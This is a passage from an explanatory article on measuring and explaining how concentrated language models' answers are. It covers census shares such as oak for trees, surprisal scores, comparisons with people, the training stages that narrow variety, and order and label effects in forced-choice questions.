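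That scale suits language models because the log-odds between two tokens equal the difference between their scores divided by the temperature. If a prompt raises oak's score by a fixed amount relative to a single alternative, the log-odds rise by the same amount at any baseline, while the change in percentage points depends on the baseline.

In the birch example, the odds rise about fivefold, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 10. For smaller samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing a few thousand plausible shares for each version from its Bayesian distribution, calculating the odds ratio for each pair of draws, and using the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

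Converting to log-odds doesn't add information, though. If every run gives the same answer, the raw counts give infinite odds, and any adjustment that makes the odds finite leaves a very wide interval. Distinguishing 99% from 99.9% requires more runs or the model's token probabilities.

### Testing many prompts

A 95% interval for a difference will exclude zero about one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If a researcher compared a model with itself on all 96 of Parikh's prompts, about five prompts would appear to show a difference, and the chance of at least one false positive would be over 99%.

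The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.05% for 96 prompts. The rise from 100 to 122 would not meet this threshold, but the birch result easily would, because chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the m results from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed). It then finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 5% × k/m and accepts every result up to that rank. This limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%.

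Choosing what to test after seeing the counts creates the same problem, but it is harder to notice. A researcher who looks through 30 trees and tests only the one whose share changed the most has in effect run 30 tests.

A correction for multiple comparisons accounts only for chance. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of his 105 models for unusual overlap in their rare answers, and his first test still flagged 259 pairs after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. But many models avoid common answers more than others do, and two such models will overlap even if they have nothing else in common. When he accounted for how often each model avoided the most common answer and how unusual its alternatives were, no pairs remained. He attributes this partly to the small number of rare answers that any two models share, so the result doesn't rule out that some pairs are related.

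### Error that more runs cannot reduce

Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating one prompt reduces only prediction noise. Ten thousand runs of the tree question would estimate oak's share to within about one percentage point, but only for that prompt and setup. A small change in wording could move the share by much more.

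## How concentrated are models' answers in practice?

Oak's 95% share in Parikh's census is high but not exceptional. His 105 models come from more than twenty labs, and he counted two answers as the same only if the cleaned words matched exactly. Even so, in 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses pooled across all models. These answers included the Sahara for deserts (99%), quartz for minerals (98%), hammer for tools (95%) and carrot for vegetables (92%).

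Other categories were much more mixed. Honesty, the most common virtue, made up 23% of answers, and the top reptile, sound and country each made up about 30%. The median share for a category's most common answer was 58%. When given the prompt "Pick a word", which names no category, the models answered "serendipity" 372 times out of 816, or 46%. "Apple" was second with 44, and the models gave only 122 different words in total.

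The less common answers were concentrated too. When models named an inventor other than Edison, they named Tesla 95% of the time, and when they named a condiment other than ketchup, they named mustard 91% of the time. Small or obscure models don't explain the pattern, since the 87 models from major labs picked "serendipity" 49% of the time and the other 18 picked it 28% of the time.

### Repetition within a model and agreement between models

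A pooled share combines how often each model repeats itself with how often different models give the same answer. Suppose 100 models are each asked repeatedly to name a pet, and half of all the answers are "dog" and half are "cat". The pooled counts would be the same whether every model split its answers evenly or 50 models always said "dog" and the other 50 always said "cat".

Entropy can distinguish the two cases. If every model contributes the same number of answers, the entropy of the pooled answers equals the average entropy within each model plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models. The pooled entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but it comes entirely from variation within models in the first and entirely from differences between them in the second.

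A pooled share of 95% for oak is possible only if nearly every model names oak nearly every time, but the 46% for "serendipity" could come from a few dozen models that always pick the word or from a hundred that pick it about half the time.

To measure repetition separately, Parikh divides the number of different answers by the number of runs, as in his temperature check. For 95 of the 105 models the average is 0.35 or less, or fewer than three different answers in eight runs. Microsoft's Phi-4 averages about five in eight. Two versions of the same model can differ widely. DeepSeek's v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while its successor v3.2 did so in only seven.

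A model can also give the same answer every time and still differ from most other models. Claude Fable 5 named mango as its fruit in all eight runs and always named gouda as its cheese, while most models answered apple and cheddar.

### Scoring one model against the rest

To measure how far a model departs from the others, Parikh uses what he calls answer-choice surprisal. Each answer gets a score:

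s = −log₂ [(c + 1) / (N + V)]

Here c is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave in the category, and V is the number of different answers that any model gave. Because of the added 1, an answer that no other model gave gets a high score instead of an infinite one.

Suppose one of the models in the census answered "Pick a word" with "serendipity" six times and "lantern" twice. "Lantern" appeared 24 times in the whole census, so the other models gave 808 answers, including 366 of "serendipity" and 22 of "lantern". The two scores are

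- "serendipity": −log₂ (367 / 930) ≈ 1.34 bits
- "lantern": −log₂ (23 / 930) ≈ 5.34 bits

The average over the eight runs is (6 × 1.34 + 2 × 5.34) / 8, or about 2.34 bits. A word that no other model gave would score 9.86 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers in all categories. Each extra bit means its answers are typically half as common among the other models.

The scores range from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, with the next highest at 3.68. Models from the leading US labs average 1.54 and those from Chinese labs 1.59, while models retrained by community developers or tuned to play a character average 2.50. A high score doesn't necessarily mean useful variety. Thirty-two percent of Phi-4's answers were unique to it. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and found that 15 were valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral. Most of the other seven didn't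 belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

Newer models from the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families tend to have lower scores than older ones, but several recent Claude models have higher scores than their predecessors. When Parikh compared only models of a similar size class, he found no reliable trend across the major providers.

A high surprisal score, like the pooled share, can reflect either unusual favourite answers or more varied sampling. A model whose answers vary more gives rare answers more often, and across the panel surprisal has a correlation of 0.85 with the measure of different answers per run. Greedy decoding helps to separate the two explanations for the 58 models whose providers applied it. Phi-4's score fell from 5.30 to 3.32, so much of its unusualness came from sampling, though its score was still the highest. Where the provider did not apply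 greedy decoding, Parikh's scores for each model's most common answers alone are more useful. They show that Claude Fable 5 differs from most models in its favourite answers rather than in how widely it samples. It scored 1.81 on this measure and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.08, a slightly larger gap than on the full score.

### Testing simpler explanations

The instruction to reply with one word might have favoured certain answers, so Parikh asked the questions again without it and recorded the first answer that each reply committed to. Oak's share was 94% with the limit and 95% without it. Removing the limit barely changed apple's share but lowered rose's from 93% to 85%. The limit mattered most for people's names. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word replies, at 59%, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common when the limit was removed. This is probably because "Picasso" is a complete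 answer in one word.

The limit had more effect on the ranking of the models, whose scores with and without it had a rank correlation of only 0.58. This objection therefore casts doubt on a single model's place in the ranking, but little doubt on the pooled favourites.

Word frequency alone does not explain why models' answers are so concentrated. Parikh compared the answers with word frequencies from large collections of text and found that the top answer was the most frequent candidate in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up 4 of 828 vegetable answers, and "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models had drawn from the same candidates in proportion to word frequency, the top answers would have averaged 12% of answers instead of 63%.

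Word frequency has some influence, since more common words tended to get more answers within a category, but it can't explain why models choose one answer so much more often than the others. A better way to look for an explanation is to examine the stages of training at which this concentration appears.

Claude models were among the subjects of the census, and they also helped write its analysis code and edit its text. The raw answers and scripts are public, so other researchers can recount the answers.

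### Compared with people

People also have favourite answers, but Parikh found their answers less concentrated than the models' in 18 of the 20 categories he could compare. The human data were category-production norms collected from US undergraduates around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. For trees, oak made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of the students'.

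Models rarely gave some answers that were common among people. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of the students but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. Students agreed more than models on country, a clear exception to the pattern, because 66% of them named the United States, where they lived. Models named it in only 2 of 820 answers. Models have no home country to think of first, so this result is weak evidence about how varied people's answers are in general.

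These figures count repeated answers from each model but only one from each student, so the models' concentration reflects both repetition by each model and agreement between models. To make the comparison fairer, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories for which he had the full human distribution. The top answer then took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. The models mostly chose from a small subset of the students' answers, with 92% of their votes going to answers that at least one student had given.

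The comparison has other limits. The students were starting a list, not giving a single answer. The 20 shared categories also tend to have an obvious typical member, so the models' answers are more concentrated there than in the full census. Answers from a more diverse group than undergraduates at American universities would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap between people and models.

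The norms can't show how often a person would repeat an answer. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) measured this for a different kind of question in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They showed people and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 pairs of short life stories that differed in income, length of life and much else, and asked which life they would prefer. About 2,000 people saw one pair again four weeks later and made the same choice 74% of the time. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs in separate calls at temperature 1. It repeated its choice roughly 92% of the time when it answered directly and 94% when it reasoned first. These two percentages are estimated from the correlations between its first and second choices (0.83 and 0.88, compared with 0.49 for people), given that each story in a pair won about half the time.

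GPT-5.4 was therefore more consistent than people, but the two tests weren't equivalent. A person's mood and circumstances can change in four weeks, whereas the model was the same fixed version both times. The order of the stories also affected the model's direct choices about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction. If the repeated questions kept the original order, this effect would have made the model look more consistent.

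### Alternatives a model can list but rarely chooses

A model that nearly always gives one answer may still represent the others. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to choose a destination for an air traveller leaving Indianapolis. In 300 separate calls at temperature 1, it chose Chicago O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway 3%. At temperature 0.2, it chose O'Hare every time.

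They then asked the same model to write out a probability for each possible destination. Its answers covered 34 airports at temperature 1, and the five most likely had only 46% of the total probability. The entropy was 4.25 bits, compared with 0.18 for the single choices, so the effective number of destinations was about 19 instead of 1.1.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a bag holds 20 red balls and 16 of each of five other colours. Someone who knows this and has to guess the colour of a ball drawn at random should always say red, even though red is only slightly more likely than any other colour. Similarly, a model that always chooses O'Hare might rate it far above the alternatives or barely above them. The 97% share shows how reliably O'Hare comes first, but not how far behind the other 33 airports are, and 32 of those never appeared in the single choices.

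Huang and colleagues interpret the single choice as the model's best guess and the written distribution as its beliefs about all the outcomes. The second interpretation is less certain, because the model generates the percentages as text in response to a different request, and they may not describe anything it uses when it picks one airport. Huang and colleagues also didn't compare the distributions with what real travellers do, and the single-choice figures come from a pilot with one model and one departure airport.

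The written distributions also show much less agreement between models than the census does. Huang and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama across 20 descriptions of travellers, and any two models gave the highest probability to the same destination in only 5% to 30% of cases. How much models agree depends on the question and how the researcher asks it.

### Asking for a random pick

The census prompts ask a model to name a tree, not to say which tree it prefers. In studies that do ask about preference, a useful control is to also ask for a random member of the same category. If a model says "oak" in 95% of runs whether the prompt asks for its favourite tree or a random one, asking for its favourite gives no extra evidence that it prefers oaks.

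Models are poor at picking at random. In an early test, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, asked ChatGPT for uniformly distributed numbers between 0 and 1, and the 510 numbers they collected were far from uniform. More recently, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports 200 calls for each of several kinds of random pick. The model gave 42 in 78% of calls when asked for an integer from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% when asked for one from 1 to 10, and G in 47% when asked for a letter of the alphabet.

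Answers stay concentrated even when the prompt excludes the favourite. When the prompt ruled out 42, the same model answered 37 in 52% of calls. Parikh saw something similar when he asked 44 models for an unusual fruit. Durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%.

Random numbers are another case where models can each repeat an answer without agreeing with one another. Five models from other families each had a favourite number between 1 and 100: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. *Failure to Mix* (2025) lists 37, 42 and 73 as numbers that language models are known to overuse, so there is some overlap, but models agree far less on a number than they do on oak.

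The results can depend on the language of the prompt and on the number of options. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models asked to flip a coin gave heads and tails almost equally often in one language but nearly always gave the same side in another. Most models favoured 3, 7 and their negatives when choosing an integer from −10 to 10, yet most came close to uniform when asked for a random four-digit PIN. An even spread across 10,000 possible PINs is hard to verify, because 10,000 random draws would leave more than a third of them unseen. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude from questions about trees and small numbers that models can't vary their answers.

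A model's description of its choice as random is not good evidence that the choice was random either. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, examined forced-choice answers that were described as random in the model's reply. For two models across five sets of questions, between 65% and 98% of these answers favoured a particular target, where random picks would have given about 50%. Telling models to answer randomly made little difference.

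Researchers can use a model's random picks as a baseline even if they aren't uniform. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) does this for models that grade texts with numerical scores. It estimates a model's bias towards certain numbers by averaging its token probabilities over many differently worded requests for a random number. One version puts the grading instructions before the request, because the bias may vary with the task. A preference study could similarly look for trees that the model picks more often when asked which it prefers than when asked to pick at random.

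This control can't rule out a preference, because a model that answers "oak" in both conditions might favour oaks and fail to suppress that preference when asked to choose at random.

### Longer answers and a disputed measure

Most requests to a chat assistant call for more than one word, and exact matching doesn't work for longer replies because they can express the same idea in different sentences. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 replies to each from each of 25 models at temperature 1. They used an embedding model to convert every reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close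 to 0 for unrelated ones.

In one study, the average similarity of a single model's replies to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced an identical motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Whether 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues compared it with random pairs of replies to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that almost any two sensible replies to the same request will score higher than that, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the random pairs as "not a matched baseline".

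For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues searched the original replies for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas. The median similarity was about 0.7 with either method, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two replies express the same idea.

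The effect is smaller after accounting for this objection, but it remains. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Jiang and colleagues reported that replies to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the ideas directly, using a language model to label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of 2,150 of the original replies and a weaver in only 3%. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 new replies from 15 more recent models. The second group was therefore mostly an artefact of the picture, but the concentration on one idea was real. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so it is a poor guide to the typical request.

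Neither study shows whether people's answers would be less concentrated. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and a large share of people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human participants to find out, but they suspected that language models had written most of the replies, so they didn't use the replies as a baseline.

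## Why do models give nearly the same answer every time?

A chat assistant that answers "oak" has been through pretraining and several stages of post-training, and any of these stages could have narrowed its answers. After pretraining, developers train the model on example replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then optimise it against ratings using either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without training a separate model to predict the ratings. Many recent pipelines finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, such as maths problems.

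### Typical examples in the training text

Word frequency explains little of the concentration in the census, but typicality might still explain some of it, since a typical example of a category needn't be a common word. People may write "potato" more often than "carrot" but still choose "carrot" when they need an example of a vegetable. A base model could learn this habit from ordinary text.

Parikh tested this by comparing the probabilities that base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models ranked the census's most common answer first in 56% to 68% of the 96 categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT did not raise that figure, and in OLMo 3.1 32B it was 68% before and after. Much of the ranking was therefore in place before assistant training.

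With the right prompt, a base model will also give concentrated answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had base models complete a sentence offering a metaphor about time. Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, it compared time to a river in 87% of 100 runs. With that opening, OLMo 3 7B compared time to a thief in 85% of runs, and Qwen3 8B did so in 76%. Answers on other topics were less concentrated, and the most common comparison for nostalgia made up only 16% to 31% of answers.

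The habit may come from earlier chat assistants rather than from human writing. Recent pretraining text probably includes many of their replies, and a cheerful opening may lead a base model to imitate them. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the other models to converge. They also found that a base model's most common comparison didn't always remain the most common after fine-tuning, so pretraining seems to make a few comparisons likely without always determining which one the final model favors.

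### Fine-tuning on similar replies

The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo and Tülu models, publishes a copy of each model after every stage of post-training. For three of these models, Parikh ran each of his 96 prompts 20 times on every copy. The table shows how often the answers matched the census's most common answer, with the average entropy of the answers in brackets.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
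|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% (3.19 bits) | 54% (1.35) | 58% (1.15) | 57% (1.09) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% (3.04 bits) | 37% (1.87) | 43% (1.49) | 42% (1.43) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% (3.92 bits) | 22% (2.93) | 19% (2.88) | 18% (3.00) |

SFT is the largest step in all three, and in Tülu 3 the later stages move the answers slightly away from the census's favourites.

In OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT raised the token probability of the census favourite, among the six or so candidate answers, from 44% to 58%. This is a much smaller rise than in the sampled answers, where the favourite went from 23% to 54%. Much of the gap between the two rises probably comes from base-model text that never properly answered the question.

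SFT could narrow the answers because the example replies resemble one another. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an open model that kept writing stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern to 3,053 such stories in its post-training data.

The evidence for "serendipity" is weaker. OLMo 3.1 32B began to pick the word only after SFT. Parikh found it in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of those examples include a simulated tool that returns random words, and it returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times. This is a correlation based on very few examples. The word's share of the model's answers also fell, from 14% after SFT to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning, so we can learn little from this model about why the word is so popular in the census.

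Fortier and colleagues tested the effect of examples directly by fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors that taught it the format "[topic] is a [comparison]". None of the 30 used the five topics they planned to test or the comparisons that usually go with them. The model still had a clear favourite comparison for four of the five topics, such as a river for time.

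They then added a single metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the metaphor used the comparison that was already the most common, that comparison's share reached 48% to 92%, depending on the topic, but the sixth most common comparison reached only 1% to 12% when the metaphor used it. Absurd food metaphors had no effect. After training on "Time is a sandwich", the model still compared time to a river in 48% of runs.

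They conclude that SFT can amplify a habit but can't introduce one. That is too strong, because in their own follow-up the model did learn the food metaphor for time once the training set contained five to seven copies of it, less than 1% of the examples. An unlikely answer takes more repetition to teach than a likely one, but a developer who generates thousands of example replies with one model could easily supply that repetition.

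### From a small reward gap to a near-unanimous answer

Preference training assigns each answer y a reward r(y), a number that predicts how well raters would like it. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) describes the usual aim, which is to earn a high average reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the one that SFT produced. In symbols, training looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

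Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new model matches the reference and grows as the two differ more. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. DPO has essentially the same objective, although it never computes the reward separately.

At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The gain from a little more probability must therefore be the same for every answer. Differentiating with respect to p(y) gives that gain:

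r(y) − β ln[p(y) / p_ref(y)] − β

Setting it equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The new probability is the old one multiplied by an exponential function of the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out in a comparison of two answers:

p(oak) / p(maple) = [p_ref(oak) / p_ref(maple)] × exp([r(oak) − r(maple)] / β)

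Suppose the reference model gives "oak" a probability of 0.30 and "maple" 0.20, the reward for "oak" is higher by 0.5, and β is 0.1. The old ratio is 1.5 to 1 and the exponential is e⁵, or about 148, so the new ratio is about 223 to 1. If the rewards were equal, the exponential would be 1 and the ratio would stay at 1.5 to 1.

Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater picks oak over maple with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). A gap of 0.5 then means that raters pick oak in only 62% of comparisons, but after training the model picks it almost every time. If maple had the same advantage instead, the trained model would pick maple about 99% of the time, even though the reference model favoured oak.

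The modal share therefore doesn't measure how strongly anything is valued. A reward gap of 5 with β at 1 also gives 223 to 1, but raters would then pick oak in more than 99% of comparisons. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell the two cases apart, because the share depends on the reward gap, the penalty and the reference model.

A β of 0.1 is realistic. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, gives this value for Zephyr, an open chat model. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) calls the penalty crucial for keeping a model's output varied. This is consistent with the formula, where raising β to 0.5 would reduce the ratio for the same reward gap to only about 4 to 1.

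Real training may stop short of this optimum or overshoot it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that DPO widens the margin between two replies even when the preference between them is weak, which makes the model confident about noisy ratings. Raters also probably never compared "oak" with "maple" as one-word replies. Any reward gap between them probably carries over from ratings of other text and may not reflect anyone's opinion of the trees.

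### Ratings that favour familiar answers

A systematic reward gap could come from raters' preference for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports Zhang and colleagues' finding that annotators tend to favour replies that are more probable under base models, even when the replies are equally correct. This tendency is called typicality bias. Predicting the ratings more accurately wouldn't remove it, because even perfect predictions would reproduce it.

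The formula shows what such a bias would do. Suppose raters have no other reason to choose between the answers, and their taste for the familiar adds a bonus of α × ln p_ref(y) to the reward. The optimum becomes

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

Lowering the temperature produces the same sharpening. If α and β are both 0.1, training squares each probability, just as sampling at temperature 0.5 would, and the ratio of oak to maple rises from 1.5 to 2.25. If α is 0.5 and β is still 0.1, the ratio rises to about 11. But training builds the sharpening into the model, so a researcher who samples at temperature 1 still gets it.

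Typicality bias is a good explanation for why preference training would favour the obvious answer over an equally good one. It is harder to say how much the bias contributes to a count of trees, because that depends on how strong it is (the size of α) for one-word answers. Using models as raters probably wouldn't help, because Parikh reports that Jiang and colleagues found that model judges and reward models also favour the most common outputs.

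### The first words of a reply

Asking for a one-word answer may also test a model where its output varies least. Parikh cites work by Yang, Li and Holtzman (2026) showing that post-training concentrates probability most strongly at the first positions of a reply. A longer reply can start the same way every time and still vary later, but a one-word answer ends before that can happen.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that when the prompt asked for a random choice, the scores of the options sometimes differed by more than 14. At temperature 1, a gap that large makes the higher-scoring option over a million times as likely as the other. Raising the temperature to 2 halves the gap, but the odds are still about 1,100 to 1, so a higher temperature can't make the choice even.

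Liu found that longer replies varied more. He asked Alibaba's Qwen3-14B 50 factual questions ten times each and grouped replies with similar wording. All ten replies fell into one group for 32% of the questions when the limit was 40 tokens, but for only 8% when it was 200. As he acknowledges, some of the drop is an artefact, because long texts share a smaller proportion of their wording even when they make the same point.

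### Which stage matters most?

Parikh places the largest drop in variety at SFT, whereas Liu attributes the loss mainly to DPO. Liu compared the base, SFT and DPO versions of Zephyr on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. He sampled each question ten times at temperature 1 and counted the groups of similar replies.

The base model's ten replies never all fell into a single group. After SFT they did for 3 of the 200 questions (1.5%), and after DPO for 8 (4%), but the difference between three and eight could be due to chance. The average number of groups is more informative, and it fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 to 8.01. This comparison probably understates the effect of SFT, because ten replies can form at most ten groups. The base model was already close to that limit, so the count could have missed a large loss of variety.

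His best evidence for DPO is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which fell from 1.70 bits to 1.52 after SFT and then to 1.12 after DPO, so DPO had more than twice the effect of SFT. But the average covers every token in a reply, so it also reflects changes in phrasing that leave the answer the same.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed OLMo 3 7B through different training routes. They collected 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code and stories, and used embeddings to measure how much the replies differed in meaning. The Think version, which learned from the written reasoning of two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and almost nothing afterwards. The Instruct version was 38% below the base model after SFT and lost another 23 percentage points at DPO.

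The Instruct figures support either side, because the Instruct model's fine-tuning started from the Think model's SFT version, which had already lost 62% of its variety. A second round of SFT, on replies from more varied sources, then restored some variety, and DPO removed about as much. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the training data as well as the method. A set of models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety on average, so reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily cause a collapse either.

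Some of the variety disappeared only because the model improved. On one set of programming problems, 38% of the drop in variety remained when the researchers looked at correct answers alone, and the rest came from the model making fewer mistakes. Fewer mistakes can't explain a loss of variety on the tree question, since "maple" is as correct as "oak".

Fortier and colleagues attribute the uniformity to SFT. They sampled 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests from two sizes each of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. After SFT, the replies to most requests already had an average cosine similarity above 0.7, and later stages raised it only slightly. However, their comparison of stages doesn't include a base model, so it can't show how much SFT changed the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection also applies, because replies with different ideas can score 0.7 too. Their more useful finding is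 that nearly the same requests had the most uniform replies after SFT as after DPO and reinforcement learning.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, measured how much the answers depend on wording. They gave 15 random-choice tasks, such as rolling a die, to OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, using 100 different openings for the reply, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening. The base models' distributions varied widely with the opening. After SFT, all the openings led to nearly the same distribution, which closely matched the base model's distribution for one particular opening. Later training stages mostly moved more probability onto the options that were already common in that distribution.

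This narrowing differs from a rise in modal share, because a distribution can become insensitive to wording and still be spread over many numbers. The match with the base model is also less impressive than it sounds, because Samanta and colleagues picked the closest of 100 openings. None of the 100 openings produced a match for random colours or one-word metaphors, which are more like the tree question.

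Preference training can appear to reduce variety by one measure and preserve or increase it by another. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) had GPT-4o judge whether replies differed in ways that mattered for the task. By that measure, further preference training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not reduce variety and sometimes increased it. But that model had already been through post-training, so it may have had little variety left to lose.

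Most of the disagreement is therefore about measures and training recipes. Tülu 3 8B is the best check, because four of the studies tested it. Liu found that its average number of groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 at SFT and then recovered to 9.31, which fits the small rise in entropy that Parikh found by the end of training. Fortier et al. and Samanta et al. found a little more narrowing after SFT on their own measures. None of the four found that preference training was the main narrowing step in this model. Preference training seems to matter more in Zephyr and the Instruct version of OLMo 3, which is a real difference between pipelines.

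SFT is the best-supported explanation for one-word answers, but the evidence comes from three models made by one developer. The sharpest drop in variety that Liu measured was in Qwen3-14B, whose replies formed 9.26 groups per question in the base version and 3.58 in the chat version. Alibaba has not published the version in between, so outside researchers can't tell which training stage caused the drop.

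## How much of the result comes from the answer format?

Training shapes which answers a model favours, but the answer format also affects the counts. This effect can be small for open questions. For example, lifting the one-word limit in Parikh's census barely changed the shares of oak and apple. Closed questions require the researcher to make more choices about the format, such as the order of the options, their labels, whether to include "no preference", and whether the model can reply with more than a letter or a number.

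### The same pair in two orders

Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 times to choose between x and y, listing x first as option A in half the trials and y first in the other half.

| Order | Runs choosing A | Runs choosing x |
|---|---|---|
| x is option A | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| y is option A | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Both orders | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

Someone who ran only the first order, with x as option A, would report a 90% preference for x, and someone who ran only the second, with y as option A, would report a 70% preference for y. Across both orders, the model chose x in 60% of the runs but option A in 80%, so position had more influence than content.

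Log-odds can separate the two influences if they add up on that scale. The log-odds of choosing A are 2.20 when x is A and 0.85 when y is A. Their average, 1.52, is the pull towards A. Half their difference, 0.67, is the advantage of x, which on its own would give x a share of 66%. The pooled share of 60% therefore slightly understates the preference, and a stronger pull would make it understate the preference more. If the pull doubled and x's advantage stayed the same, the model would choose A in about 98% of runs when x is A and 91% when y is A, and x's pooled share would fall to 53%.

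*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) contains a real case of this shrinkage. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions it had written, the order of the texts determined its choice for 72% of the items. The model-written text won 63% of all trials, but 83% of the items on which Llama made the same choice in both orders. We can't simply treat the higher figure as correct, because the items on which Llama's choice stayed the same are probably those with the clearest difference in content.

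Asking the question once in each order is not enough to detect a position effect. If in 10% of runs a model picks the option it usually rejects, whatever the order, its two answers will disagree for 18% of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) even though position has no influence. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) allows for two error rates, one for when the better text comes first and one for when it comes second. A single run per order isn't enough to estimate the two rates separately or tell which is larger. Li separated them with repeated runs for six models that compared slogans, poems and other texts, and found the rates generally similar. Much of what looked like position bias in those models may therefore have been ordinary inconsistency.

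### Position or label?

Option A in the table is listed first, so swapping x and y can't show whether the model favors the first position or the letter A. To find out, the researcher also has to run versions in which the first option is labeled B.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey. Every model had a substantial bias for or against the letter A, even when the researchers moved that letter to other places in the list. When they averaged over the possible orders, the base models' answers were close to evenly split on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still mostly closer to an even split than to the census responses.

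This result undermined some earlier claims about whose opinions language models represent. The demographic groups that models had seemed to agree with most were the ones whose own answers came closest to an even split. A model that answered at random would have seemed to agree with them too.

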